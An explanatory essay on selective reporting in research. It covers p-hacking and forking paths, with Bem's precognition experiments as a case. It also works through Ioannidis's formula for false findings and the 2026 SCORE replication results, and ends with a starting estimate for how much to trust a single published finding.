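# Selective reporting of analyses: how far to trust published evidence and claims that are hard to test

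## What selective reporting is and why it misleads

Selective reporting means choosing which analyses, outcomes or studies to publish based on their results. It can happen in any field that draws conclusions from data, even when every published number is correct. It misleads readers when they treat a selected result as if it were the only one. In psychology the problem became a central concern during the 2010s, and Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018), who took part in the debate, call this period of self-examination "Psychology's Renaissance".

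### The basic statistical terms

Suppose a researcher asks 100 students to learn a chapter, half by rereading it and half with flashcards, and then gives everyone the same test. The flashcard group averages 72 points and the rereading group 68. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 10 points in each group. The 4-point difference is the effect size. To compare results from different tests, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation. This gives Cohen's d, which is 0.4 here.

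Two groups of 50 would differ a little by chance even if flashcards did nothing. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect and the researcher had fixed the analysis beforehand. Here it is about .048, just below the usual .05 threshold for calling a result statistically significant. This does not mean there is a 4.8% chance that flashcards do nothing, because the calculation assumes that they do nothing.

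With a gap of 3 points, the p-value would have been about .14, and the researcher would have had a null result, meaning one that is not statistically significant. Null results are easy to mistake for proof that there is no effect. The power of a study is the probability that it gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. If flashcards really add 4 points, a study of 100 students has a power of only about 50%, so about half of such studies would miss the benefit.

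Selective reporting breaks the last condition in the definition of the p-value, that the researcher fixed the analysis beforehand. Each additional test of a nonexistent effect brings another 5% chance of a significant result. The chance of at least one significant result in k independent tests is 1 − 0.95^k, or 14% for three tests and 64% for twenty. A researcher who runs twenty tests and reports only the best one can truthfully claim p < .05, but that result is very little evidence that the effect exists.

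### Where the selection happens

Selective reporting can leave out whole studies. Studies are more likely to be published if their results are significant or welcome. This is called publication bias, and psychologists say the other studies end up in the "file drawer". Most articles don't list what was left out, but the psychologist Daryl Bem's *Feeling the Future* (2011), which reports experiments on precognition, mentions near the end a small experiment that gave chance results and several personality measures that failed to predict anything.

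Within a study, researchers can drop an outcome or present a minor one as the main result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated a mild version of this in 2011, and the psychologist Mark Rubin re-examines their work in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2024). Their simulated researcher measures two related outcomes, tests each of them and also their average, and reports whichever is significant. When there is no real effect on either outcome, the researcher still finds a significant result 9.5% of the time, nearly double the nominal 5%.

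Researchers who study only one outcome must still choose a specification, the complete set of decisions about data, variables, model and test. Trying several analyses and reporting those that reach significance is called p-hacking. The same three psychologists demonstrated it by deliberately reaching an absurd conclusion from real data. In their analysis, students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than students who heard a different song (p = .040). The analysis adjusted for the age of the students' fathers, and without that adjustment the p-value was .33.

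Finally, a researcher can write the hypothesis after seeing the results. A reader commenting on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), gives a medical example. A trial compares three doses of a drug, and the records happen to include each patient's sex. Someone notices that women on the high dose did much better than men on the low dose, and tests that difference. Three doses and two sexes make six groups, or fifteen possible pairs, and the researchers compared all of them by eye before choosing one. If the article then presents that comparison as the one the trial set out to make, readers can't tell that the researchers also looked at the other fourteen.

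Nelson and colleagues describe how psychologists' worry moved from missing studies to p-hacked analyses. One practical reason to take p-hacking at least as seriously as missing studies is that a researcher can get a significant result from a single data set by choosing among outcomes and specifications. A researcher who only left nonsignificant studies unpublished would need about twenty studies of a nonexistent effect for each significant result, which is slow and expensive.

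### Why the reader needs the reporting rule

How much a reported result should change a reader's mind depends on how someone decided to report it. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin in the essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favors heads could then be almost anything, depending on how that person chose which flips to report.

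Since the two kinds of coin start out equally likely, we only need to compare how probable the announcement is under each.

Suppose the speaker picked flips four, six and nine in advance and would have reported them whatever the results. A heads-biased coin gives heads on all three with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and a tails-biased coin with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. The odds are 8 to 1, so the probability that the coin favors heads is 8/9, or about 89%.

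Now suppose the speaker looks at all ten flips and, whenever there are at least three heads, names three of them at random. The listener learns only that there were at least three heads. A heads-biased coin gives zero, one or two heads with probability (1 + 20 + 180)/3¹⁰ = 0.0034, so it leads to an announcement with probability 0.9966. For a tails-biased coin, these probabilities are (1,024 + 5,120 + 11,520)/3¹⁰ = 0.2991 and 0.7009. After an announcement, the probability that the coin favors heads is 0.9966/(0.9966 + 0.7009), or about 59%, not much higher than the 50% the listener started with.

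If instead the speaker reports every head, the seven unmentioned flips were tails. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and each tail halves them. Three heads and seven tails give odds of 2³ to 2⁷, or 1 to 16, so the probability that the coin favors heads is 1/17, about 6%. The speaker's true statement about three heads is therefore strong evidence that the coin favors tails.

Small changes in the rule also change the probability. A speaker who names the first three heads and then stops has also revealed that flips one, two, three, five, seven and eight were tails, and the probability is 11%. The coin, the flips and the words are the same in all of these cases, so a listener who does not know the rule cannot calculate the probability.

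Yudkowsky finds the same structure in the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room, the contestant should switch. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching is a disaster. A published finding with p = .03 leaves its reader in a similar spot. It could be the one comparison that the researchers had planned, or the best of thirty, and the printed number is the same. (Arguments that an advocate chooses for one side raise the problem as well.)

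### One test can still be a selected test

Few researchers would recognize themselves in the speaker who goes looking for heads. In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), Gelman and the psychologist Eric Loken argue that selection does not require any such search. They distinguish four procedures, writing y for the data, T for the test statistic and φ for all the choices that go into an analysis, such as which participants to exclude, which variables to adjust for and which comparison to make:

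- A fixed test. Only one test is in question, and the researcher computes it: T(y).
- A test chosen in advance. Many tests were possible, but the researcher settled on φ before seeing the data: T(y; φ).
- A single test chosen after seeing the data. The researcher computes one test, but would have computed a different one had the data been different. The choices depend on the data: T(y; φ(y)).
- Fishing. The researcher computes many tests and reports the best: T(y; φ_best(y)).

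When critics bring up multiple comparisons, researchers tend to hear an accusation of fishing. They answer, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis, and take this to mean that they chose the test in advance. Gelman and Loken think researchers usually chose that single test after seeing the data. The "forking paths" in their title are analysis choices that would have been different had the data been different.

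Running only one test does not protect against false positives if the researcher chooses the test after looking at the data. Suppose a treatment does nothing for men or for women. A researcher plots the averages, sees a wider gap between treated and untreated women than between treated and untreated men, and tests only the women. If the two groups are equally large and equally variable, the wider gap will be significant whenever either gap would have been. The chance of a false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, instead of 5%, even though the researcher computed only one p-value.

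Gelman and Loken argue that analyses a researcher never ran can still count against a result. They admit that this sounds odd, but point out that a p-value is already a claim about data that never occurred. It is a measure of how often a result this extreme would turn up across other samples, so it matters what the researcher would have done with those samples. They also have evidence that researchers could have chosen differently, because two articles on the menstrual cycle, published in *Psychological Science* in the same year, defined the comparison differently. Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink, counted days 6 to 14 as fertile and compared them with all other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting intentions, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy called their choice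 standard practice in the field, and perhaps it was, but the other choice was apparently standard too.

In another case, the researchers themselves reported changing their analysis after seeing the result. Petersen and colleagues were studying men's arm size and their views on redistribution, and found that their key result was not significant among American students when they used the scale from their Danish study. They judged two of its questions unreliable in the United States and removed them, after which the result was significant. Unreliability is a respectable reason to remove questions, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have looked for it if the full scale had given a significant result.

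### Bem's precognition experiment

Bem reported nine experiments, with more than a thousand participants, that tested whether future events can influence people in the present. All but one gave a statistically significant result, and a leading psychology journal published them. The argument over studies like these helped start the reform movement in psychology, according to Kekecs and colleagues in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (2023).

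In the first experiment, 100 Cornell students each completed 36 trials in which they saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the guess, so a score above 50% would suggest that the students could sense the future. They were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures (p = .01, d = 0.25) and 49.8% of the time for all other pictures. There were 1,560 erotic trials, so the whole finding amounts to fewer than 50 correct guesses above the 780 expected by chance.

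Gelman and Loken list other results that would have served equally well as evidence of precognition. Students might have beaten chance on all the pictures together, or only on the nonerotic ones, perhaps because the erotic ones were distracting. Better scores in the second half of the session would have suggested learning, and better scores in the first half fatigue. Men might have succeeded with erotic pictures and women with romantic ones. Even scores below chance on the erotic pictures would have counted, since arousal could interfere with precognition.

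Bem's article contains an example of this. In an earlier experiment in the series, women had shown an effect with highly arousing pictures and men had not. Bem attributed this to the men being less aroused, and gave them more explicit pictures from then on. The first experiment in the article found no sex difference, which needed no explanation, but Bem would have had one ready if a difference had appeared. The design also changed during the experiment, with the erotic pictures appearing among negative and neutral ones in 40 sessions and among positive ones in the other 60. Scientific American reported psychologist Ray Hyman's objection that Bem had changed the experiment midstream.

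In a reply quoted by Gelman and Loken, Bem and the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson say that the hypothesis was there from the beginning. Earlier "presentiment" studies had reported bodily arousal a few seconds before people saw an erotic image, but none before a calm one. By their account, the experiment therefore tested whether students could locate erotic images more often than chance, and the other pictures were included because a further question was still open. The central hypothesis, they write, "was not formulated from a post hoc exploration of the data". In the published version of the reply, *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, they add that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set.

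This is a better defense than most. The main test simply compares one average with 50%, which leaves much less room for choice than deciding which days count as fertile. Bem had also fixed a minimum of 100 sessions in advance, because this would give 80% power to detect an effect of the size usual in the field. Gelman and Loken accept the account of Bem's motives, but object that a scientific hypothesis, such as that people sense erotic images in advance, corresponds to many statistical hypotheses, and that choosing the scientific one does not settle which statistical one will count as success. Only a dated record of the analysis could show which one Bem had chosen beforehand, and he had none, like nearly everyone in psychology at the time.

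In a 2017 interview, which the blog Replication Index (2018) reproduces, Bem called all of his past experiments "rhetorical devices" and said, "I used data as a point of persuasion". This makes it harder to rely on his recollection in place of a record, though it doesn't prove anything about what happened in this experiment. New data provide better evidence. When Kekecs and colleagues repeated the first experiment in many laboratories, with safeguards against selective analysis, participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time. That result makes chance by far the most likely explanation for the original 53.1%, whether or not choices in the analysis contributed, but it cannot identify which choice, if any, did.

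### Rubin's objection

Rubin has argued for some years that tests a researcher never ran cannot invalidate the one they did run. In *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem* (2017), he still accepted much of Gelman and Loken's argument. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's tradition of testing treats the 5% threshold as a limit on errors over a long run of exact repetitions of a study. Forks in the analysis matter in that tradition because different repetitions would take different paths. Rubin gives an example with three forks (removing an item from a scale, transforming the scores, and adjusting for another variable), which produce eight possible tests and, by his calculation, a long-run error rate of 33.66%. But he argues that the paths not taken are irrelevant if a researcher follows Ronald Fisher and reads the p-value as a measure of evidence in the sample at hand, or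 uses Bayesian methods.

The 33.66% error rate is too high for most forks. It is the chance that at least one of eight independent tests is significant (1 − 0.95⁸), and a researcher who takes one path per sample would reach it only by choosing a significant test whenever one existed. If the rule is to transform the scores when they are badly skewed, and the skew is unrelated to the difference under test, the error rate stays close to 5% however many forks there are. Forks raise the error rate when the choice tends to favor a significant result, as it did for the researcher who tested the women because their gap was wider.

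By 2024 Rubin had taken a stronger position. He now argues that the relevant long run is one in which the researcher always performs the test that the article reports. Someone who adjusts for father's age makes a claim about a test with that adjustment. If there is no effect, that test will be significant in 5% of samples, whatever other tests the researcher ran and left out. Rubin thinks a correction is needed only when the researcher would accept any one of several tests as grounds for a single joint conclusion, which he considers uncommon. He gives the example of a researcher who compares how much men and women like ice cream in many European countries but reports only France. He says this may bias claims about Europe but not claims about France.

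This is correct as a statement about the French test, but readers see only the tests that somebody reported. Suppose there are twenty countries and no real difference in any of them. If the researcher chose France in advance, readers would be misled 5% of the time. If the researcher reported whichever country turned out significant, readers would be misled 64% of the time, each time about a particular country. Similarly, the speaker's habits don't affect the chance that the fourth flip lands heads, but a listener who ignores those habits gets the wrong answer.

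Bayesian methods don't remove the problem of selective reporting, since the coin calculation is itself Bayesian and needs the reporting rule as an input. Bayesian analyses of Bem's data also reached very different results. In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (2011), Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues called Bem's analysis partly exploratory and, using Bayesian tests, found little or no evidence for precognition. Bem and colleagues replied with different assumptions about the likely size of such effects. Under those assumptions, the results of the nine experiments together were 13,669 times as probable if precognition is real as if it is not. Under their critics' assumptions, the ratio was 0.632. Both sides took the nine reported results as given, so neither ratio accounts for how those results came to be reported.

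The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Rubin accepts that selective reporting can mislead people about theories, and recommends remedying this with open data and reports of many alternative analyses. His 2026 paper, *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, denies that p-hacking does so in what he calls the formal inference approach. The practical difference is over what readers can do when they don't know the reporting rule. Rubin would have them judge whether the theoretical case for the reported test is good, whatever led the researcher to it. That works if the theory rules something out. In Bem's experiment, success on erotic pictures, success on the others and even failure on the erotic ones could all have counted in the theory's favor, and a reader who finds the theory coherent learns nothing about which of these results the data were bound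 to produce.

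## How much belief one published finding deserves

A reader who doesn't know the reporting rule can still roughly estimate how far to trust a finding by considering how easily the researchers could have reached significance by chance, how precise the study was for the size of effect it looked for, and how plausible the claim was beforehand. Since 2026, readers have been able to check such estimates against the results of a large replication project.

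### False positives from ordinary choices

The formula for independent tests, 1 − 0.95^k, overstates the risk of a false positive when the k tests are analyses of a single data set, because such analyses overlap. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) instead simulated 15,000 random samples with no effect and counted how often a researcher with some freedom of choice would find at least one p-value below .05.

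The simulated researcher starts with 20 participants in each group. Choosing among two related outcomes and their average gives a false-positive rate of 9.5%. Adding ten participants per group whenever the first test is not significant gives 7.7%. Adjusting for gender, or checking whether the effect differs by gender, gives 11.7%. Running three conditions and comparing any two or all three of them gives 12.6%.

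Combining these choices sharply raises the false-positive rate, even though none of the individual rates looks alarming. Flexibility about outcomes and sample size together gives 14.4%, adding flexibility about gender raises this to 30.9%, and adding flexibility about conditions raises it to 60.7%. The four choices allow about 72 possible analyses (three outcomes, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four comparisons of conditions). Because these analyses share data, they carry the same risk of a false positive as only about 18 independent tests.

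Researchers often underestimate how much checking the data as they come in raises the false-positive rate. In one simulation, a researcher starts with 10 participants per group, tests again each time after adding one more participant to each group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group. This gives a false-positive rate of 22%. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding when to stop collecting data.

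Choices of this kind are easy to defend one at a time. In about 30 articles in *Psychological Science*, the three psychologists found that researchers had discarded reaction times as "too fast" if they were under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or among the fastest 2.5%. Any of these rules could be right, so a researcher can sincerely prefer the one that happens to produce a significant result.

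The 60.7% is the false-positive rate for a researcher who uses all four freedoms and studies an effect that does not exist. The share of published findings that are false is a different number, because it also depends on how many of the effects under study are real.

### Why significant estimates are too large

Selection also distorts true findings. In the flashcard study, with 50 students per group, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is 2 points. Suppose flashcards really add 2 points. The gap between the groups must be at least about 3.9 points to be significant, so any significant result in favor of flashcards is at least about twice the true effect.

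The average exaggeration can be calculated from the normal distribution. Measured in standard errors, the estimate z has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and it is significant if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x.

- The probability of a significant result in the right direction is 1 − Φ(0.96) = 0.1685.
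- The probability of a significant result in the wrong direction is Φ(−2.96) = 0.0015.
- The power is the sum of these, 0.170, or 17%.
- The right-hand tail contributes φ(0.96) + 0.1685 = 0.4201 to the average size of a significant estimate, and the left-hand tail contributes φ(2.96) − 0.0015 = 0.0035.
- Dividing the total by the power gives 0.4236/0.170, or about 2.5.

The true effect is 1, so 2.5 is also the exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. In the flashcard study, significant estimates would average about 5 points when the true effect is 2. About 0.9% of them (0.0015/0.170) would have the wrong sign, suggesting that flashcards do harm. Sign errors are rare at this level of power, but they become common when the true effect is smaller.

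| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 1.96 | 50% | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 | under 0.01% |

When researchers, editors or readers pay attention only to significant results, the effects they see tend to be exaggerated, even if nobody p-hacks. Briggs, in *Can We Trust Social Science Yet?*, suspects exaggeration in a well-known trial from Jamaica, in which toddlers who received two years of help from community health workers went on to earn 25% more as adults. The trial had only 105 children. The effect could really be that large, but a trial of this size could hardly have detected a much smaller one, so the significant result is little help in judging whether the true effect is near 25% or much smaller.

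To use the table on a published study, a reader takes a plausible effect size from another source, such as a much larger study of something similar, and divides it by the standard error in the article. The study's own estimate is unsuitable because it may be exaggerated. If the reader treats that estimate as the true effect, a result with p = .05 always appears to have had 50% power.

### The probability that a significant finding is true

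*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) calculates the probability that a significant finding is true from the study's power, the significance threshold and the plausibility of the hypotheses that the field tests. If a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, and its studies have 50% power, then 100 of the true hypotheses will give a significant result. With a 5% significance threshold, 40 of the 800 false hypotheses will too. The probability that a significant finding is true is therefore 100/140, or 71%.

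Ioannidis writes R for the ratio of true to false hypotheses (here 200/800, or 0.25), α for the significance threshold and β for the probability of missing a true effect, so that power is 1 − β. The probability that a significant finding is true, which he calls the positive predictive value or PPV, is then:

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

He then adds a term for bias. Some analyses would not have given a significant result if the researchers had followed a sound plan and reported everything, but they end up in print as findings anyway. Ioannidis calls the proportion of such analyses u. Selective reporting is his typical example, though u also covers faults in the design of a study. The formula becomes:

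PPV = ((1 − β)R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

With u = 0.2, bias turns a fifth of the would-be null results into findings. That adds 20 of the 100 true effects the studies missed, and 152 of the 760 false hypotheses that had correctly given null results. The totals are now 120 true findings and 192 false ones, so the probability that a finding is true falls from 71% to 38%.

A u of 0.2 means that 24% of tests of nonexistent effects end up as findings. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher with a free choice of outcome and sample size got false positives in 14.4% of tests, and one who could also choose how to handle gender got them in 30.9%. Researchers can therefore reach a u of about 0.2 with only two or three ordinary freedoms, if they use them fully.

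Ioannidis assumes that bias turns nonsignificant results into positive findings at the same rate for true and false hypotheses. P-hacking probably works better when there is a real effect, since the nonsignificant results then tend to lie closer to the threshold. But even if bias produced positive findings for all 100 of the missed true effects and still for only a fifth of the false hypotheses with nonsignificant results, the probability that a positive finding is true would be only 200/392, or 51%.

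The probability that a published finding is true varies widely between kinds of research. Ioannidis puts it at about 85% for a good, adequately powered randomized trial of a treatment that had an even chance of working. It is about 20% for a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology, where one hypothesis is true for every ten that are false, and close to zero for a search through thousands of genes of which only a few have a real effect. The claim in his title, "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False", depends on a judgment that most research resembles the weaker cases.

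### Objections to the formula

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree with Ioannidis that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but deny that he has proved that most claims are false. They note that in his examples, a finding reaches a 50% chance of being true only in designs where he assumed at least a 50% chance before the study. They attribute this to his model, which treats all significant results alike, whether the p-value is .049 or .001, and includes a bias term that greatly weakens the evidence even at the "minimal" level of 10%.

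A finding's exact p-value makes a large difference to how much belief it deserves. In the same field, with a 20% prior probability, 50% power and no bias, the 71% probability that a significant result is real is an average over all significant results. The probability is only 46% for a result with a p-value of almost exactly .05, but 92% for one with p = .001. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, says that his equations work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between .01 and .05. Both claims are true, but a reader who has the actual p-value should use it.

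The bias term is harder to settle. In his reply, Ioannidis shows that the probability that a finding is true cannot exceed 1 − u/(R + u), however large the studies and however strict the threshold. With R = 0.25 and u = 0.2, that ceiling is 56%. This comes close to conceding the objection, since no single result in such a field, however strong, could be very persuasive. But the ceiling holds only if bias stays the same as the evidence gets stronger, and bias from p-hacking shrinks. When Simmons and colleagues lowered the threshold to .01, the false-positive rate for a researcher using all four freedoms fell from 60.7% to 21.5%, which corresponds to a drop in u from about 0.59 to 0.21. A very small p-value is therefore good protection against p-hacking, but it offers none against a badly designed comparison, which can produce a tiny p-value in a large enough sample.

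The two sides also disagreed about "hot" fields, in which many teams study the same question. Ioannidis argued that findings there are less likely to be true. Goodman and Greenland replied that more studies produce more false positives in total, but not a higher proportion of them. Specifying which results get reported resolves the disagreement. If ten teams test each hypothesis in the example and readers learn only that at least one team found an effect, the probability that it is real is 38%. If all ten teams publish, a real effect will produce about five significant results and a nonexistent one usually none or one, so readers can easily tell them apart.

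Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, objected that the argument rested entirely on assumed values, and tried to estimate the share of false findings from data. They collected the p-values in the abstracts of 77,430 papers from five leading medical and epidemiological journals. Significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and .05 when there is no effect, but cluster near zero when there is one. They found the mixture of these two patterns that best fitted the data, and estimated from it that 14% of the significant results were false positives, with a range from 11% to 19% across the journals.

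This is good evidence that the 2005 title does not fit the main results in leading medical journals, many of which come from large trials. The 14% is probably too low, though. Significant p-values from tests of nonexistent effects are evenly spread if researchers report all of them, but not if they report only the smallest. If someone runs twenty such tests and reports only the smallest p-value, then when it is significant it will be in the lower half of the significant range 62% of the time instead of 50%, and the method will count some of these results as real effects. The method also counts an association as true if chance did not produce it, even when its cause is not the one given in the article. That may be why the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, which publishes mostly observational work, did as well as the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

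A later study, *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023), calculates the maximum share of significant results that are false positives, without assuming how many hypotheses are true. For a given share of significant results among all tests, the proportion of those results that are false is highest if power is 100%. If 14% of all tests are significant, as in the unbiased example, at most 32% of the significant results can be false; the true figure in that example was 29%. Journals contain too many significant results, so the share among all tests, including unpublished ones, has to be estimated with a model of how results are selected.

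Another criticism is that hypotheses are rarely just true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that Ioannidis borrowed this division from how medical tests are interpreted, where a patient either has the disease or does not. Few effects in social science are exactly zero. When an effect is real but tiny, the exaggeration ratio is a better guide than the probability that the finding is "true".

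The basic arithmetic still holds. A significant result is weaker evidence when power is low, the hypothesis was unlikely to be true, or the researchers had a lot of freedom. But the arithmetic implies that most published findings are false only for particular values of R and u, which have to come from evidence about the field.

### Replicating 274 published claims

The best evidence of this kind for social science comes from SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals covering business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Replication teams used the original materials where they could, had their plans reviewed in advance, and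 preregistered them. They collected new data for 98 of the papers and used existing data for the other 66.

The replication teams found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%). Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate is 49.3% if every paper counts equally. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of the correlation, which measures the share of variation it accounts for, fell by 82%. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but these differences could easily be chance because there were only 24 economics papers and 13 education papers.

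The observed rates lie between the two that the earlier example predicts. Assuming the replications had 90% power to detect real effects, about 65% of the original findings should replicate if 71% are true, and about 36% if 38% are true. But many combinations of values fit the observed rates. A 20% prior probability with a u of 0.07 and a 10% prior probability with no bias both give a replication rate of 49%. We therefore can't tell from a replication rate alone whether a field reports selectively or reports honestly but tests unlikely hypotheses.

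The original papers provide better evidence of selection. In a sample of 200 of them, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 2,747 of 3,066 outcomes (89.6%) were significant. Without bias, the share of significant results cannot be higher than the average power. To reach 89.6% without it, researchers would have needed almost 90% power and almost no false hypotheses, in which case nearly all of the replications should have worked.

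The fall in effect sizes is also larger than selection on significance alone would produce. The median original study had 206 participants. A true correlation of 0.10 would be significant in about 30% of studies of that size, and the significant estimates would average about 0.18, so selection accounts for roughly half of the drop from 0.25 to 0.10. This estimate is rough because the medians summarize very different studies. Flexible analysis, smaller studies and real differences between the original and new settings could each have contributed to the rest.

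### Measures of success

Whether "about half" is the right summary depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. To see how the rates can differ so much, suppose an original study found a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people and its replication found 0.10 among 545, the median values for each. Several of the measures use a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

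| Measure | The replication succeeds if | Papers that succeed | The median pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the two studies combined show a significant effect in the original direction | 74.8% | succeeds |
| Small telescopes | its estimate is not significantly below the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect | 69.3% | succeeds |
| Significance | it is significant in the original direction | 49.3% | succeeds |
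| Original interval | its estimate lies inside the original study's confidence interval | 38.6% | fails |
| Replication interval | the original estimate lies inside its own confidence interval | 28.6% | fails |

The median pair succeeds on three of these measures and fails on two because there seems to be an effect, but one much smaller than originally reported. Meta-analysis is the most lenient measure because it counts the original result again, and the project chose only original studies with positive results. The interval measures are strict and count a replication as a failure even when its effect is much larger than the original. The significance rate is useful for deciding whether an effect exists, and the intervals for planning to spend money on an effect of the published size.

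López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested the thirteen measures on simulated studies like those in SCORE and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to judge whether the replication succeeded. Methods that combine each pair and correct for bias in the original study gave estimates much closer to the replication's. They still rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, depending on the method. Many findings that failed to replicate may therefore be real but too small to matter much.

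Replication researchers also have some freedom to influence their results, because the choice of measure makes such a difference. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects and found no overall improvement over time. It also found signs that researchers are more likely to report how often the confidence intervals overlap when that figure is extreme.

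### What a failed replication shows

A replication can fail even if the original researchers hid nothing. Planned tests still give some false positives, and a project that repeats only positive results will include these along with the real effects.

A failed replication can also be wrong. The median replication in SCORE had 99.6% power, but that was power to detect the effect size reported in the original paper. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 545 people has about 65% power. A finding that had an even chance of being true before such a study still has a 27% chance of being true if the study fails to detect it.

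A replication may also differ from the original study in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues discuss a 2009 American study that used Barack Obama as its example of a president. They ask whether a replication should use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Such differences seem to have affected some results. For 24 of the 274 claims, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance would have produced only about seven, even if all the original effects had been zero. Either some effects reverse between settings, or some of the analyses understated their uncertainty.

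Success has limits too. If both studies share a faulty measure or a misleading comparison, the second will repeat the mistake of the first.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

If careful readers can tell good findings from bad ones, they don't have to give every finding the same 50% chance. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, collected forecasts for 3,000 papers. One group of forecasters traded on prediction markets, where an asset's price served as the probability of replication, and another discussed each claim in small structured groups. The researchers could check the forecasts against only 37 replications. Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, both methods rated the claim that replicated higher about 76% of the time. When the forecasts were treated as yes-or-no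 predictions, median accuracy was 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* gives 76% and 78%, which it labels as the results of the best-performing variants.

Predicting whether a finding will replicate takes less expertise than one might think. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time from a description alone, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

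Computers were bad at predicting replication at first. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, built three AI systems for SCORE, and none could separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds. It scored entries by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores were better, and answering 50% every time would score .25. None of the ten teams beat .25 in the first round. All fifteen did in the second, after the organizers had released the first round's outcomes for training. In the last round, which used 41 claims about health behavior, eight of fifteen did. The claims that the models rated in the top fifth replicated 78% of the time in the second round and 61% in the last, compared with 33% and 29% for those in the bottom fifth.

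This is useful information, but a new study is much better. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that markets can predict replications to some extent, but that running the replication provides far more information about the finding.

### A starting estimate

For a single significant finding from a well-known social science journal, a reader can start by assuming a 50% chance that a large, careful replication would find a significant effect in the same direction. To estimate the size of the effect, it makes sense to multiply the published figure by about 0.4, the ratio of the two medians in SCORE. These numbers come from papers published up to 2018, and newer work may be better or worse.

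Other fields need different starting points. Ioannidis's 85% is reasonable for the main result of a large randomized trial, and Jager and Leek's estimate for leading medical journals is similar. At the other extreme, *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

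In the forecasting results, claims that the best models rated least likely to replicate did so about 30% of the time, and those rated most likely did so 60% to 80% of the time. This suggests that a careful reading of an article alone should rarely move the estimate from 50% to as far as 5% or 95%. The p-value is the easiest thing to check, and .001 deserves far more confidence than .04. The estimate should go up if the sample is large or the claim fits what is already well established. It should go down if the result appears only in a subgroup or the effect seems too big for its cause, especially in a small study.

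The article may also reveal how much freedom the researchers had. Simmons and colleagues want authors to state how they decided when to stop collecting data, and to list every variable and condition. They also want authors who exclude participants or adjust for another variable to report the result without the exclusion or adjustment. An article that does all this deserves a little more trust. If an article reports only the adjusted result, the reader should assume that the unadjusted one was less impressive.

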